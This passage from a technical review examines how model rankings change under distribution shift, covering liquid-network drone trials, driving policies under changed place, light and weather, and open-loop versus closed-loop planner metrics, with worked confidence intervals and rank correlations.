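ClimaX degraded the most in every column but still ranked first in every test, with the lowest absolute error. Its precipitation error for EC-Earth3, for example, rose from 0.793 to 0.860. Agana Navarro and colleagues describe this pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and stability.

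A percentage change in error can make an accurate model look fragile because its starting error is small. If model A's error rises from 0.80 to 0.86 and model B's from 1.00 to 1.05, A has degraded by 7.5% and B by 5%, although their errors grew by nearly the same amount and A is still much more accurate. This could explain some of the differences in precipitation, but not those in temperature, where ClimaX's error rose while the other two models improved. ClimaX's lead in temperature shrank, and a larger change in climate might eliminate it.

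Agana Navarro and colleagues suggest that a transformer's global attention may be more sensitive to such changes than the local filters of a convolutional network. Their experiment can't separate the effect of attention from the effects of ClimaX's pretraining or its different learning rate. All three emulators fitted even the historical data poorly, with errors of about 0.8 to 1.1, while the best emulators typically reach 0.2 to 0.3. A better-trained U-Net might therefore degrade quite differently. On these figures, ClimaX is still the best of the three for a high-emissions projection, but none is accurate enough to be a good choice.

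## Drones flown in unfamiliar surroundings

A drone's steering commands change its camera's next image, so a small error can take the drone to an angle that no training image shows, where the next error may be larger. Researchers therefore distinguish between open-loop tests, in which they feed a network recorded images and examine the commands it produces, and closed-loop tests, in which the network flies the drone.

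*Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known closed-loop comparison of architectures in new surroundings. The MIT researchers trained six networks on a human pilot's flights in a wood, then flew them without retraining in another part of the wood, on a campus lawn and on a brick patio. Two of the six were liquid networks, a kind of recurrent network, and these did best on the patio. The researchers concluded that this level of robustness is exclusive to liquid networks.

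### How a liquid network works

An LSTM updates its memory once per input, however much time has passed since the last one. In a liquid network, a differential equation describes how each unit's state x changes continuously:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)·x + f·A

Here τ is a fixed time constant, A is a learned constant, and f is the output of a small neural network that depends on the current input and state. The state decays at the rate 1/τ + f, so the unit's effective time constant is

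1 / (1/τ + f) = τ / (1 + τf)

The word "liquid" refers to this varying time constant. If τ is one second and f is 0, the unit takes one second to cover about 63% of the distance to its resting value. If a new input raises f to 4, the time constant drops to 0.2 seconds, and the unit responds five times as fast.

A neural circuit policy (NCP) arranges such units in four sparsely connected layers, modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. A computer has to solve its equations numerically, which is slow. The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) replaces them with an approximate formula:

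x(t) = σ(−f·t)·g + (1 − σ(−f·t))·h

The small networks f, g and h share their first layers, t is the elapsed time, and σ is the same function as in the LSTM's gates. The formula mixes two candidate states, g and h, in proportions that depend on t. If f is 2, g has a weight of 34% after a third of a second and 12% after one second.

An LSTM can also vary how quickly it forgets, because its forget gate depends on the input. The clearer differences are that the liquid network's equations include elapsed time and that both liquid networks in the trial had sparse wiring.

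### The flight trials

Chahine and colleagues cut the pilot's recordings into separate approaches to a target. They also made artificial approaches by repeatedly cropping a single photograph so that the target moved to the centre and grew. Each network began with a CNN of the same design, which reduced every image to 128 numbers and was trained together with the rest of the network. The trial therefore compares the parts after the CNN. Besides the LSTM, NCP and CfC, they tested two non-liquid recurrent networks that include a differential equation (ODE-RNN and GRU-ODE) and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the sequence.

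The target was a red camping chair about 10 metres away. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 2 metres and kept the chair in the centre of the image for 10 seconds. It failed if the drone lost sight of the chair for good or took more than 30 seconds to reach it. On the patio, the researchers added other chairs as decoys, some of them red. Each network made 40 flights in each place, with these success rates:

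| Network | Training wood | Other wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the training wood, the CfC succeeded on 34 flights and the LSTM on 33. On the patio, the CfC succeeded on 27 and the LSTM on 11. Like the hypothetical image classifier above the common line, the CfC did much better in the new place than its score in the wood would suggest.

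The light and wind differed between the places, as well as the scenery. Compared with the training wood, the CfC did slightly better on the lawn, and three networks did better in the other wood. Part of any drop in performance between two places may therefore come from the conditions on the day.

### Kendall's tau with six networks

Six networks make 15 pairs. Between the training wood and the lawn, three pairs changed order, so τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. Between the training wood and the patio, only the two liquid networks swapped, so τ = (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. The order changed less on the patio, although most networks did worse there than on the lawn. The gaps between networks did change on the patio, where the CfC's lead over the LSTM grew from 2.5 points to 40, but τ depends only on order.

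With only six networks, chance can produce a fairly high tau. A random order would reach 0.60 or more about 7% of the time (49 of the 720 possible orders) and 0.87 or more less than 1% of the time. A few flights can also change tau. On the lawn, the LSTM had 25 successes and the NCP had 23, and three more successes for the NCP would have raised tau from 0.60 to 0.73.

The TCN came last everywhere, which adds five matching pairs to each comparison. Without it, tau falls to 0.40 for the lawn and 0.80 for the patio. This particular TCN had not learned to fly the task. It succeeded on only 3 of 40 flights in the training wood and could hardly do worse elsewhere, so its results are almost no evidence about generalisation. The cause could be the architecture or the tuning, since the researchers chose each network's settings by its error on recorded flights, and a low error there doesn't guarantee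 stable flight. To find out whether TCNs generalise worse, researchers would first need one that flies well in the wood.

### What forty flights can separate

If a network succeeds on 27 of 40 flights, its true success rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 67.5%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. For a success rate p in n flights, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

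[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For the CfC on the patio, p is 0.675 and n is 40. The formula gives (0.723 ± 0.153)/1.096, or 52% to 80%. If researchers repeated the 40 flights many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. These are the intervals for the three best networks:

| Network | Training wood | Lawn | Patio |
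|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 71–93% | 77–96% | 52–80% |
| NCP | 91–100% | 42–71% | 37–67% |
| LSTM | 68–91% | 47–76% | 16–43% |

The CfC and LSTM intervals do not overlap in either setting, with a wide gap on the patio and a narrow one on the lawn. The LSTM scored higher than the NCP on the lawn, but their intervals overlap almost completely, so this is weak evidence that their ranking reverses there.

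On the patio, the NCP's interval overlaps the LSTM's, but the difference between the two networks is probably real. A 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the two Wilson intervals by Newcombe's method, runs from about 4 to 43 percentage points in the NCP's favour.

The best-supported reversal in these trials is between the two liquid networks. The NCP had 6 more successful flights than the other in the training wood but 13 fewer on the lawn. An engineer choosing between them by their results in the wood would have picked the NCP, which succeeded in 57.5% of its flights on the lawn, compared with 90% for the other network.

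The intervals treat every flight in a place as independent and equally likely to succeed. Flights made in the same sun and wind probably have correlated outcomes, which would make the real uncertainty larger. The intervals also cover only one trained copy of each network, and another copy of the same design might fly quite differently.

### Farther targets and altered images

In the training wood, Chahine and colleagues also started the drone farther from the chair, with 10 flights from each distance. At 10 metres, the familiar distance, the LSTM, NCP and CfC succeeded every time. At 20 metres, the CfC succeeded nine times, the NCP five times, the ODE-RNN once and the others never. The Wilson intervals at 20 metres are 60–98% for the CfC and 0–28% for the LSTM, so these two networks performed very differently there despite their identical scores at 10 metres. At 30 metres, the CfC succeeded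 twice and the NCP once, which is too few successes to rank the networks. The published table gives the TCN a success rate of 5% at 10 metres, which is impossible with 10 flights.

The CfC also outperformed the LSTM in other tests. On a course of three chairs with decoys nearby, the CfC completed 14 of 20 runs and the LSTM completed 6. When the researchers turned the chair or hid half of it behind a curtain, the LSTM's successes on the lawn fell by at least half. The CfC's fell by about a tenth when they turned the chair by 90° and by about a third when they hid half of it.

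For the open-loop image-perturbation test, the researchers changed the brightness, contrast or saturation of images from recorded flights, or added noise. They fed each network the original and altered images, converted its velocity commands into two flight paths, and measured how far apart the paths ended. The CfC's paths diverged least under all four changes. The NCP was robust to three of them but sensitive to saturation.

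This measure rewards consistent commands even if they are wrong, so a network that flew straight ahead whatever the camera showed would get a perfect score. The LSTM was among the most consistent networks after the liquid ones, yet it missed the target on nearly three-quarters of its patio flights. The researchers had also trained the networks on random changes of the same four kinds, so the milder versions in the test were not really new.

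### Whether only liquid networks are robust

The claim of exclusivity rests on a comparison with four other designs, none of which was a transformer or used image features from a large pretrained model. *Flex* (2024) uses such features for drone navigation and compares several designs for the part that turns them into commands. A transformer stayed closest to the expert's commands and flew more smoothly than a convolutional or a plain feed-forward network. Chahine and colleagues had a practical reason to leave out large models, which need more computing power than a drone carries, but the omission limits their claim to small networks.

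They attribute the robustness to causality. According to earlier theoretical work they cite, the liquid equation has the form of a dynamic causal model if f meets certain conditions. Such a model represents outside interventions on a system separately from its internal workings. They argue that this helps a liquid network learn to steer by the chair rather than the background. But training may not find the right causes, even if the equation can represent cause and effect. The NCP uses the liquid equation directly, and on the lawn it did no better than the LSTM. Continuous time can't be the whole explanation either, because the ODE-RNN and the GRU-ODE also use it, and the LSTM beat both in all four places.

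The researchers also mapped which parts of each image the CNN responded to most. The liquid networks' maps highlighted the chair more clearly from the start of the flight. In some failed flights, the LSTM's map also highlighted the chair, but the drone flew elsewhere. The researchers suspect that these failures came from a mismatch between what the CNN and the recurrent part had learned.

A more serious problem is that the researchers flew only one trained network per architecture. An automatic search had tried 40 combinations of settings for each architecture and kept the one with the lowest error on recorded flights. In the bracket experiment, changing only the seed could move a network's score on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 points. If flight networks vary anywhere near as much, testing one network per architecture gives only weak evidence about the architectures, however many flights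 each network makes.

### What retraining showed

Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, later trained networks entirely in simulation and used them to fly a real drone in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*. They built the simulator with Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a real room from photographs as millions of small coloured blobs that a computer can render from any angle. The network had to fly the drone to a coloured target, then turn left if the target was red or right if it was blue.

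The main CfC trained on images at irregular time intervals, which a standard LSTM can't use. The fairer comparison for the LSTM is another CfC, which also trained on three images per second. The table shows success rates on a single target or, in the rendered room, on the first of two targets.

| Network | Rendered room (100 runs) | Real room (40 runs) | Real lawn (40 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC, irregular intervals | 96% | 75% | 50% |
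| CfC, three images a second | 79% | 55% | not reported |
| LSTM, three images a second | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

The second CfC and the LSTM performed similarly in the simulator but differed widely on the real drone, where their Wilson intervals are 40–69% and 5–26% respectively. The ranking from the first trials therefore also held on a new task with new training data.

For these flights, Quach and colleagues trained each architecture five times and flew the copy with the lowest validation error. Their appendix shows how much such copies can differ. In a simpler simulator, they trained five copies of the main CfC design and five of an LSTM that received the elapsed time as an extra input. They tested each copy on courses of 100 targets, although the training flights had only one target each. The table shows the average number of targets each copy reached, sorted from best to worst within each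 design.

| Network | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 94.4 | 94.2 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 41.1 |
| LSTM with elapsed time | 9.9 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Quach and colleagues attribute the difference in averages to architecture, but the CfC's advantage comes entirely from two of its five copies. The other three average 5.6, slightly below the LSTMs. If a team had trained one network of each kind, the LSTM would have won in 8 of the 25 possible pairings. No LSTM came near 94, so the liquid design seems able to reach scores that the LSTM design did not, but only two of the five copies did so.

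Testing the drones on a familiar task, reaching a single target that started in a corner of the image, might have identified the best copies in one group of five CfCs but not in another. In the first group, the two best CfCs succeeded every time and the other three between 73% and 89% of the time. The second group had trained on flights that started with the target anywhere in the image instead of at its edges. In that group, the copy with the best corner score (83%) reached 10.3 targets on the long course, while the one with the worst (60%) reached 83 targets. Ordinary LSTMs averaged 95% on the corner test, above the first group's 89%, so a ranking on familiar conditions would have put the LSTM first.

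The training data mattered as much as the architecture. When the researchers halved the width and height of the area where the target could first appear, the same CfC design averaged 5.1 targets, fewer than the LSTMs in the table.

Size is another possible cause. The recurrent part of the LSTM had about 308,000 parameters, 25 times as many as the CfC's 12,300. A larger network may memorise details of its training scenes more easily. Without an LSTM of the CfC's size to compare, it's hard to say how much of the advantage comes from the liquid equations and how much from having fewer parameters.

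All four networks did poorly when Quach and colleagues trained them on the simpler simulator's plain images and tested them in the photorealistic room. No network reached the first target and turned correctly in more than 23% of runs, and the main CfC did so in 3%. Liquid networks can evidently fail under a large visual change too.

### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated the MIT comparison, in which liquid networks and an LSTM flew the same task in changed scenery. *Robust Flight Navigation with Liquid Neural Networks* (Kao, 2022), an MIT master's thesis sometimes cited alongside that comparison, reports the same project. Kao co-authored the 2023 article, and his adviser, Daniela Rus, co-authored both flight studies.

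Later papers have repeated the claim without testing it in flight. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (Zong, Bierly and colleagues, 2025), a review of liquid and other recurrent networks, describes robust flight in new scenery as unique to liquid networks, citing one source. Its experiments on other tasks had mixed results. An LSTM had slightly lower error than a liquid network at predicting the motion of a simulated walking robot. A CfC was about as good as a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, at predicting the next state of intensive-care patients, and had 10–11% lower error when predicting five steps ahead. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) also cites the drone result as established.

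The closest independent test changed the timing of the controls instead of the scenery. In *LNN-Fly*, a study from Shenzhen, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained drones to avoid obstacles using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. They trained all the networks at 30 commands a second, then slowed the control rate in a different simulator. Their own liquid-style design is also called LNN-Fly, and one version of it always assumes a thirtieth of a second between commands, whatever the true interval. The table gives the number of successful flights out of 20. In the last column, the rate alternated between 30 and 5 commands a second, and the LiDAR data refreshed only at every third command.

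| Network | 30 a second | 8 a second | 5 a second | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNN-Fly | 20 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| LNN-Fly, fixed interval | 20 | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| Standard CfC | 20 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| LSTM | 20 | 15 | failed | failed |

The networks again performed equally well under familiar conditions but differed under new ones, where the standard CfC did better than the LSTM. This study also gives better evidence of the cause, because the two versions of LNN-Fly differ in whether they use the true elapsed time. With 20 flights per setting, the two versions' confidence intervals overlap at 5 commands a second (39–78% and 11–47%). But the version that uses the true elapsed time did better in all seven settings where the command rate was always or intermittently below 10 a second and at least one version could fly.

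This mechanism probably doesn't explain the MIT results. The drone and onboard computer were the same in every place, so uneven timing should have hurt the LSTM in the training wood as well as on the patio. Huang and colleagues also flew LNN-Fly on a real drone, and it succeeded in all 20 indoor flights, but they report no real flights by the LSTM or the standard CfC.

Some evidence suggests that other recurrent designs can also be robust. Wang and Chen (2026), in *FLYNN*, built a recurrent network from the wiring of a fruit fly's brain and trained it to steer a simulated robot by camera. They report that it withstood unfamiliar data and the loss of its cameras better than hand-designed networks of similar size. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, added a LiDAR input to this network and compared the result with two networks that process images with a CNN. With the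 LiDAR switched off, all three reached the goal in about 84% of runs in the familiar arena. When the researchers replaced the checkerboard surfaces with photorealistic textures, the fly network succeeded in 44.2% of runs and the other two failed every run.

The fly network isn't liquid, because the rate at which each unit loses past information is fixed after training. Its result is some evidence against the claim that only liquid networks keep working in new surroundings, although neither study compared it with a liquid network.

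Mahzarnia and Jamshidi also retrained the original fly network without LiDAR. On the new textures it succeeded in 29.2% of 500 runs, compared with about 42.1% in Wang and Chen's study. The retrained network's Wilson interval, 25–33%, excludes the published figure. The training budget and test protocol also differed, so the random seed may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, 500 runs can measure one trained network quite precisely and give a poor estimate of how the same architecture will perform when retrained.

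## Driving policies under changes of place, light and weather

In the drone trials, the scenery, light and wind changed together, so a failure on the patio could have come from any of them. In a simulator, researchers can change one condition at a time. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) does this for driving policies, networks that turn camera images into steering and throttle commands. The study is a preprint and uses a single simulator, VISTA, which re-renders recordings of real drives from wherever the policy has steered the car.

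### Counting the changed factors

Mallak and Maalouf describe each environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). Their main training environment is a rural scene on a dry summer day, with cars. They sort the test environments by how many of the five factors differ from it. An urban scene on a dry summer night with cars differs in two factors, scene and time. A rural scene on a snowy winter day with cars also differs in two, season and weather.

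Each policy drove 100 episodes per environment. An episode lasts 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or just under seven seconds, and succeeds if no failure stops it early. That is long enough for a car to drift off the road but too short to test most of a real journey. Some of the published rates, such as 60.6%, can't be counts out of 100, so they may be averages over several sets of episodes or averages of the share of each episode completed.

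### Architecture and frame history

Mallak and Maalouf trained a plain fully connected network, a CNN and a vision transformer on the same 14 recorded drives. Across all the changed environments, mean success was 36.9% for the fully connected network, 40.4% for the CNN and 57.2% for the transformer. They also trained two policies that receive 16 frames (about one second) instead of one. The table shows success rates by the number of changed factors.

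| Policy | None | One | Two | Three | Mean, changed environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% |
| CNN | 100% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% |
| Transformer, 16 frames | 61.0% | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 49.2% |
| Recurrent CNN, 16 frames | 59.0% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 39.4% | 47.0% |

In the training environment, the single-frame CNN and the transformer both score 100%, so an ordinary test would have given no reason to choose between them. The recurrent CNN scores 59% there, but it leads the single-frame CNN by 13 points after one change, and the two are level after three. This clear ranking reversal is of little use to an engineer, because the recurrent CNN fails about four times in ten even on familiar roads and so isn't fit to drive anywhere.

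One possible reason that more frames make a policy worse is that consecutive frames reveal how the car is already turning. In recordings of a competent driver, continuing the current turn is nearly always right, so a network can learn to do that instead of responding to the road. When it drives, it then continues its own mistakes. Mallak and Maalouf didn't test this explanation and conclude only that adding frames alone is not enough.

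### Pretrained features and their delay

The largest gains came from pretraining. Mallak and Maalouf took three networks already trained on very large image collections (DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2), froze them, and trained a small transformer to drive from their outputs. Mean success in changed environments rose to 84.0% with DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2. Success barely depended on how many factors had changed. With BLIP-2, it was 89.0% for one change, 87.6% for two and 89.8% for three.

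The drawback is latency, the time a policy needs for each decision. The CNN takes about 7 milliseconds and the plain transformer 17. DINO raises this to about 40, CLIP to about 67 and BLIP-2 to 2,355. A car at 50 km/h travels about 24 centimetres in 17 milliseconds but almost 33 metres in 2,355, so the BLIP-2 policy, the most successful in the study, could not safely drive a real car at that speed. The CLIP policy scores two points lower on success but is about 35 times as fast.

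A policy can also benefit from a pretrained network without running it on the road. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a driving network's image features to resemble those of a frozen pretrained network, which they used only during training. This raised the driving score of their version of a planner called Rap from 72.8 to 83.7 out of 100, and each decision still took 20 milliseconds. Building the large pretrained network DINOv3 into the planner gave almost the same score, 83.8, but each decision took 65 milliseconds. When the features were instead trained to resemble those of an untrained network with random weights, the score fell to 71.1, so the benefit came from what the pretrained network had learned and not from the extra training constraint.

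### Which changes do the most damage

Mallak and Maalouf measured how much each change lowered success relative to the training environment, averaged over policies. Moving from country to town lowered success by about 31%, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10%, and rain lowered it by 7%. Most changes of season had moderate effects (10% from summer to autumn, 15% from summer to spring), but going from autumn to spring lowered success by 85%. That last figure must come from policies trained in autumn. The paper describes only one such policy, which was trained on a single recorded drive, so the drop may be due more to that policy than to spring.

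The changes to town and to night each reduced the policy's success by about 31%, but together they reduced it by 29%. If their effects were independent, the combined loss would have been about 52%, because 0.69 × 0.69 leaves 48%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges visible again in towns at night. Other pairs of changes led to much larger losses, such as 81% for spring to summer combined with day to night.

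Averages over different policies can create apparent interactions, so it helps to look at one policy. These are the results of the BLIP-2 policy trained only on rural summer days:

| Summer environment, with cars | Changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, night, dry | 1 | 92.1% |
| Urban, day, dry | 1 | 60.6% |
| Urban, night, dry | 2 | 84.8% |
| Urban, day, rain | 2 | 80.7% |

The same policy does better on urban roads when they are also dark or wet. VISTA builds its scenes from recorded drives, so scenes with different labels may also show different roads, and the dry urban recordings may contain harder streets or harsher shadows. Street lighting can't explain the improvement in rain. The number of changes from the training conditions is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. With three changes, on rural winter roads with snow and animals, this policy succeeded 98.7% of the time.

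### How much of the difference is architecture

Mallak and Maalouf also varied the training data, so the effects can be compared. All figures are mean success in changed environments.

| Change to the policy | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to transformer | 40.4% | 57.2% | 16.8 |
| Transformer to transformer with pretrained features | 57.2% | 84.0–88.5% | 26.8–31.3 |
| 5 to 14 recorded drives, both in summer | 52.4% | 57.2% | 4.8 |
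| Spring to summer training, 5 drives each | 45.4% | 52.4% | 7.0 |

With the season held fixed, more data gives a gain of 4.8 points, less than the effect of choosing summer drives over spring ones. The paper's reported gain of 11.8 points from more data is based on a comparison of five spring drives with 14 summer ones, so it also includes the effect of season.

Training on winter and snow gave a mean of 50.9%, and 98.0% after one change, against 65.5% for summer training. The environments one change away from winter differ from those one change away from summer, so this result does not show that training on snow prepares a policy for any single change. The snowy environments in the paper's most detailed table are all rural and by day, so the winter policy may have been tested on little more than a swap of cars for animals, which is one of the mildest changes.

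More varied training data helped the BLIP-2 policy where it had been weakest. Adding summer nights to its training raised its success on dry urban days from 60.6% to 70.1% but lowered it by 1.7 points in the original environment. Adding urban days as well raised success on urban days with animals from 63.6% to 87.5%, but success on snowy rural roads fell from 99.1% to 94.1%.

The comparison of the CNN with the transformer is the best evidence here about architecture, because both learned from the same drives without pretraining and the paper describes them as similar in size. However, the paper reports no repeat training runs with new seeds, and training one policy took about four days. The policies also shared their training settings, and Pinto and colleagues warned, when comparing image classifiers, that a shared recipe can severely handicap one family of architectures. This CNN also pools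 its features over the whole image before choosing a command, which may blur the position of the road edge, so a CNN without that step might do better.

The pretraining result is even weaker evidence about architecture. The pretrained features were tested only with a transformer, not with a CNN, so the transformer's 17-point lead might shrink or disappear if both used them. The pretrained networks are also far larger than the policies they replaced, so the gain mixes the effects of size and training data.

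### Why open-loop rankings mislead

All of these results come from closed-loop driving. Much of the field has instead ranked planners (the networks or programs that choose a car's path) by an open-loop measure. This measure is the distance between the path a planner proposes and the path a human driver took in a recording.

Suppose a policy driving at 15 metres a second turns the car one degree too far to the left every second. In an open-loop test, each prediction starts from the human driver's position, so the error after one second is always about 26 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, the heading errors add up. The car drifts 26 centimetres in the first second, 52 in the next and 79 in the third. After five seconds it is 3.9 metres off course, more than the width of a typical lane. Long before that, as with the drones, its camera shows views that no recording contains.

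Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. They scored each planner from 0 to 100 in both an open-loop and a closed-loop test. In the closed-loop test, other vehicles reacted to the planner's car.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
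|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small feed-forward network | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned, graph of lanes | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned, with attention | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Convolutional network | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |

Eight of the ten pairs reverse their order, so Kendall's tau is −0.6. The CNN was the worst of the four learned planners at predicting the human path and the best at driving. Dauner and colleagues suspect that it drove better because it received no information about the car's own motion, so the cause would be its inputs rather than convolution. A test with PDM-Open fits that explanation. When the planner had no map of the route, adding two seconds of the car's past motion to its inputs raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. The 16-frame policies in Mallak and Maalouf's study may have had the same problem.

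IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is more than twenty years old and contains nothing learned. It follows the middle of a lane and sets its acceleration by

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s\* the safe gap and δ a constant. With δ = 4, a car at half its target speed and twice the safe gap accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25, or 69%, of the maximum. IDM scores badly in open-loop tests partly because it may choose a different lane from the human driver, which is a perfectly good way to drive. Its closed-loop score may be flattering, though. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, points out that the simulated traffic follows a similar model, so IDM's assumptions about other drivers are unusually accurate there.

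Dauner and colleagues also showed that an open-loop score can double while the car drives exactly the same way. Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, simulates 15 variations of IDM and picks the best. It scored 92 in closed loop and 42 in open loop. They then added a learned network that adjusted only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car's movements stayed the same, but the open-loop score rose to 84. When the network could adjust the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58.

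These experiments gave every planner perfect knowledge of the map and surrounding vehicles, and did not test them in unfamiliar towns. They show that the two kinds of test can give conflicting results, but not which architecture would perform best in a new city.

### Whether newer scores predict driving

Since then, researchers have designed open-loop scores that check a proposed path for collisions, road edges and progress instead of its distance from the human path. The best known come from a benchmark called NAVSIM. Its original score is

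score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 0 for a serious at-fault collision, 0.5 for some lesser at-fault collisions and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The other terms measure the time margin before a collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress (EP). NC and DAC multiply the rest, so one serious at-fault collision makes the whole score zero.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator test with reacting traffic. The planners' rankings on the two tests agreed well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.79. Across seven planners, they found no significant correlation between the older distance measure and closed-loop scores.

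A tau of 0.79 means that 3 of the 28 planner pairs changed order, all of them among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores. Within those five, tau is only 0.4. As with image classifiers, a score that reliably separates weak models from strong ones may not identify the best of the strong ones. Closed-loop scores can also vary by about five points between runs of the same planner, so some of the published order may be noise.

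The most prominent reversal involves SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive can penalise as too slow, but their own data fit this explanation poorly, so the reason remains unclear. SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score of the eight planners, above two that moved ahead of it on Bench2Drive. The version of the Bench2Drive score they used also reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it.

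The eight planners also differ in their image networks, sensors and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture. Wang and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Waymo, the robotaxi company. Within one family of architectures, open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures according to a power law, but this relation did not hold across families. This suggests that an open-loop score is safer for choosing a model's size than for choosing its architecture.

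A second approach adds a limited test of recovery. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, first score a planner's four-second path from a real recorded scene. They then test the planner again from about a dozen positions near where the human driver ended up, using images rendered in advance by Gaussian splatting, the method behind the second drone study. Each of these positions i counts according to its distance dᵢ from the end of the planner's own path:

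weight = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

The method divides the weights by their sum, uses them to average the second-stage scores, and multiplies the result by the first-stage score. Because σ² is small (0.1), nearly all the weight goes to the positions closest to where the planner would have taken the car. A planner that drives well from the recorded position but cannot recover from a small deviation therefore loses most of its score. The method needs 13 decisions per scene, compared with 80 in the full simulation.

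Across 83 planners, this score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single-stage version. But the planners represent only a few designs: 22 are variants of PlanCNN, 24 are variants of Urban Driver and 37 are rule-based. All received true positions instead of camera images. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score correlates with driving on real roads.

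For planners that do drive from images, Zhang and colleagues provide a small and less encouraging comparison. They scored three planners on NAVSIM's ordinary scenes, on its hard scenes with the two-stage method, and in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator whose scenes were not used in training. These are the scores before they added pretrained features:

| Planner | NAVSIM, ordinary | NAVSIM, hard, two-stage | HUGSIM, closed-loop |
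|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 83.6 | 27.6 | 22.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 84.5 | 30.5 | 22.2 |
| Rap (their version) | 72.8 | 32.8 | 7.3 |

Rap ranked last, first and last on the three tests, and it completed only 9% of its HUGSIM routes on average. With pretrained features, all three planners improved on every test, but their order on each test stayed the same. HUGSIM differs from NAVSIM both in its scenes and in being fully closed-loop, so either difference could explain the change in ranking. The Rap tested was also a reimplementation without the original's data augmentation, which may have hurt it most in unfamiliar scenes. A recent survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends supporting any claim about a planner with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reacting traffic.

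### Other cities and datasets

Trajectory predictors forecast where other road users will go, and a planner uses those forecasts to avoid them. Researchers can test a predictor on another country's roads by switching datasets. *STEP* (2025), a platform for such tests, trained several predictors on Argoverse 2, a large collection of drives in American cities, and tested them on rounD, a dataset of traffic at German roundabouts.

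All the predictors did much worse on the roundabouts than versions trained there, and their ranking changed. FJMP had been comparable to Wayformer, a transformer, on Argoverse 2, but it generalised much worse to rounD. A third predictor, ADAPT, was generally the best without training on rounD. Once training included some rounD data, Wayformer tended to lead. The best choice therefore depends on whether an engineer can collect data in the new place. A small amount may be enough, since predictors trained on Argoverse 2 and then briefly on rounD could match those trained on rounD alone.

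How a predictor represents motion can also matter. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025) moved predictors between Argoverse 2 and the larger Waymo dataset, and reported that representing paths as polynomials improved generalisation. A polynomial builds in the assumption that vehicles move smoothly, which should hold in any city.

In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to summarise the scenes in 24 datasets and measured how similar the datasets were. Their similarity scores correlated strongly with how well trajectory predictors transferred from one dataset to another. An engineer could use such scores to choose training data for a new city before comparing any architectures.

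## Hospital models moved to new hospitals and patients

Patients, scanners, record-keeping and treatment habits change when a model is moved to a new hospital. Some of these local features predict disease in the training data, so a model can score well by learning patterns specific to one hospital, even if it has learned little about the disease.

### A network that recognised the hospital

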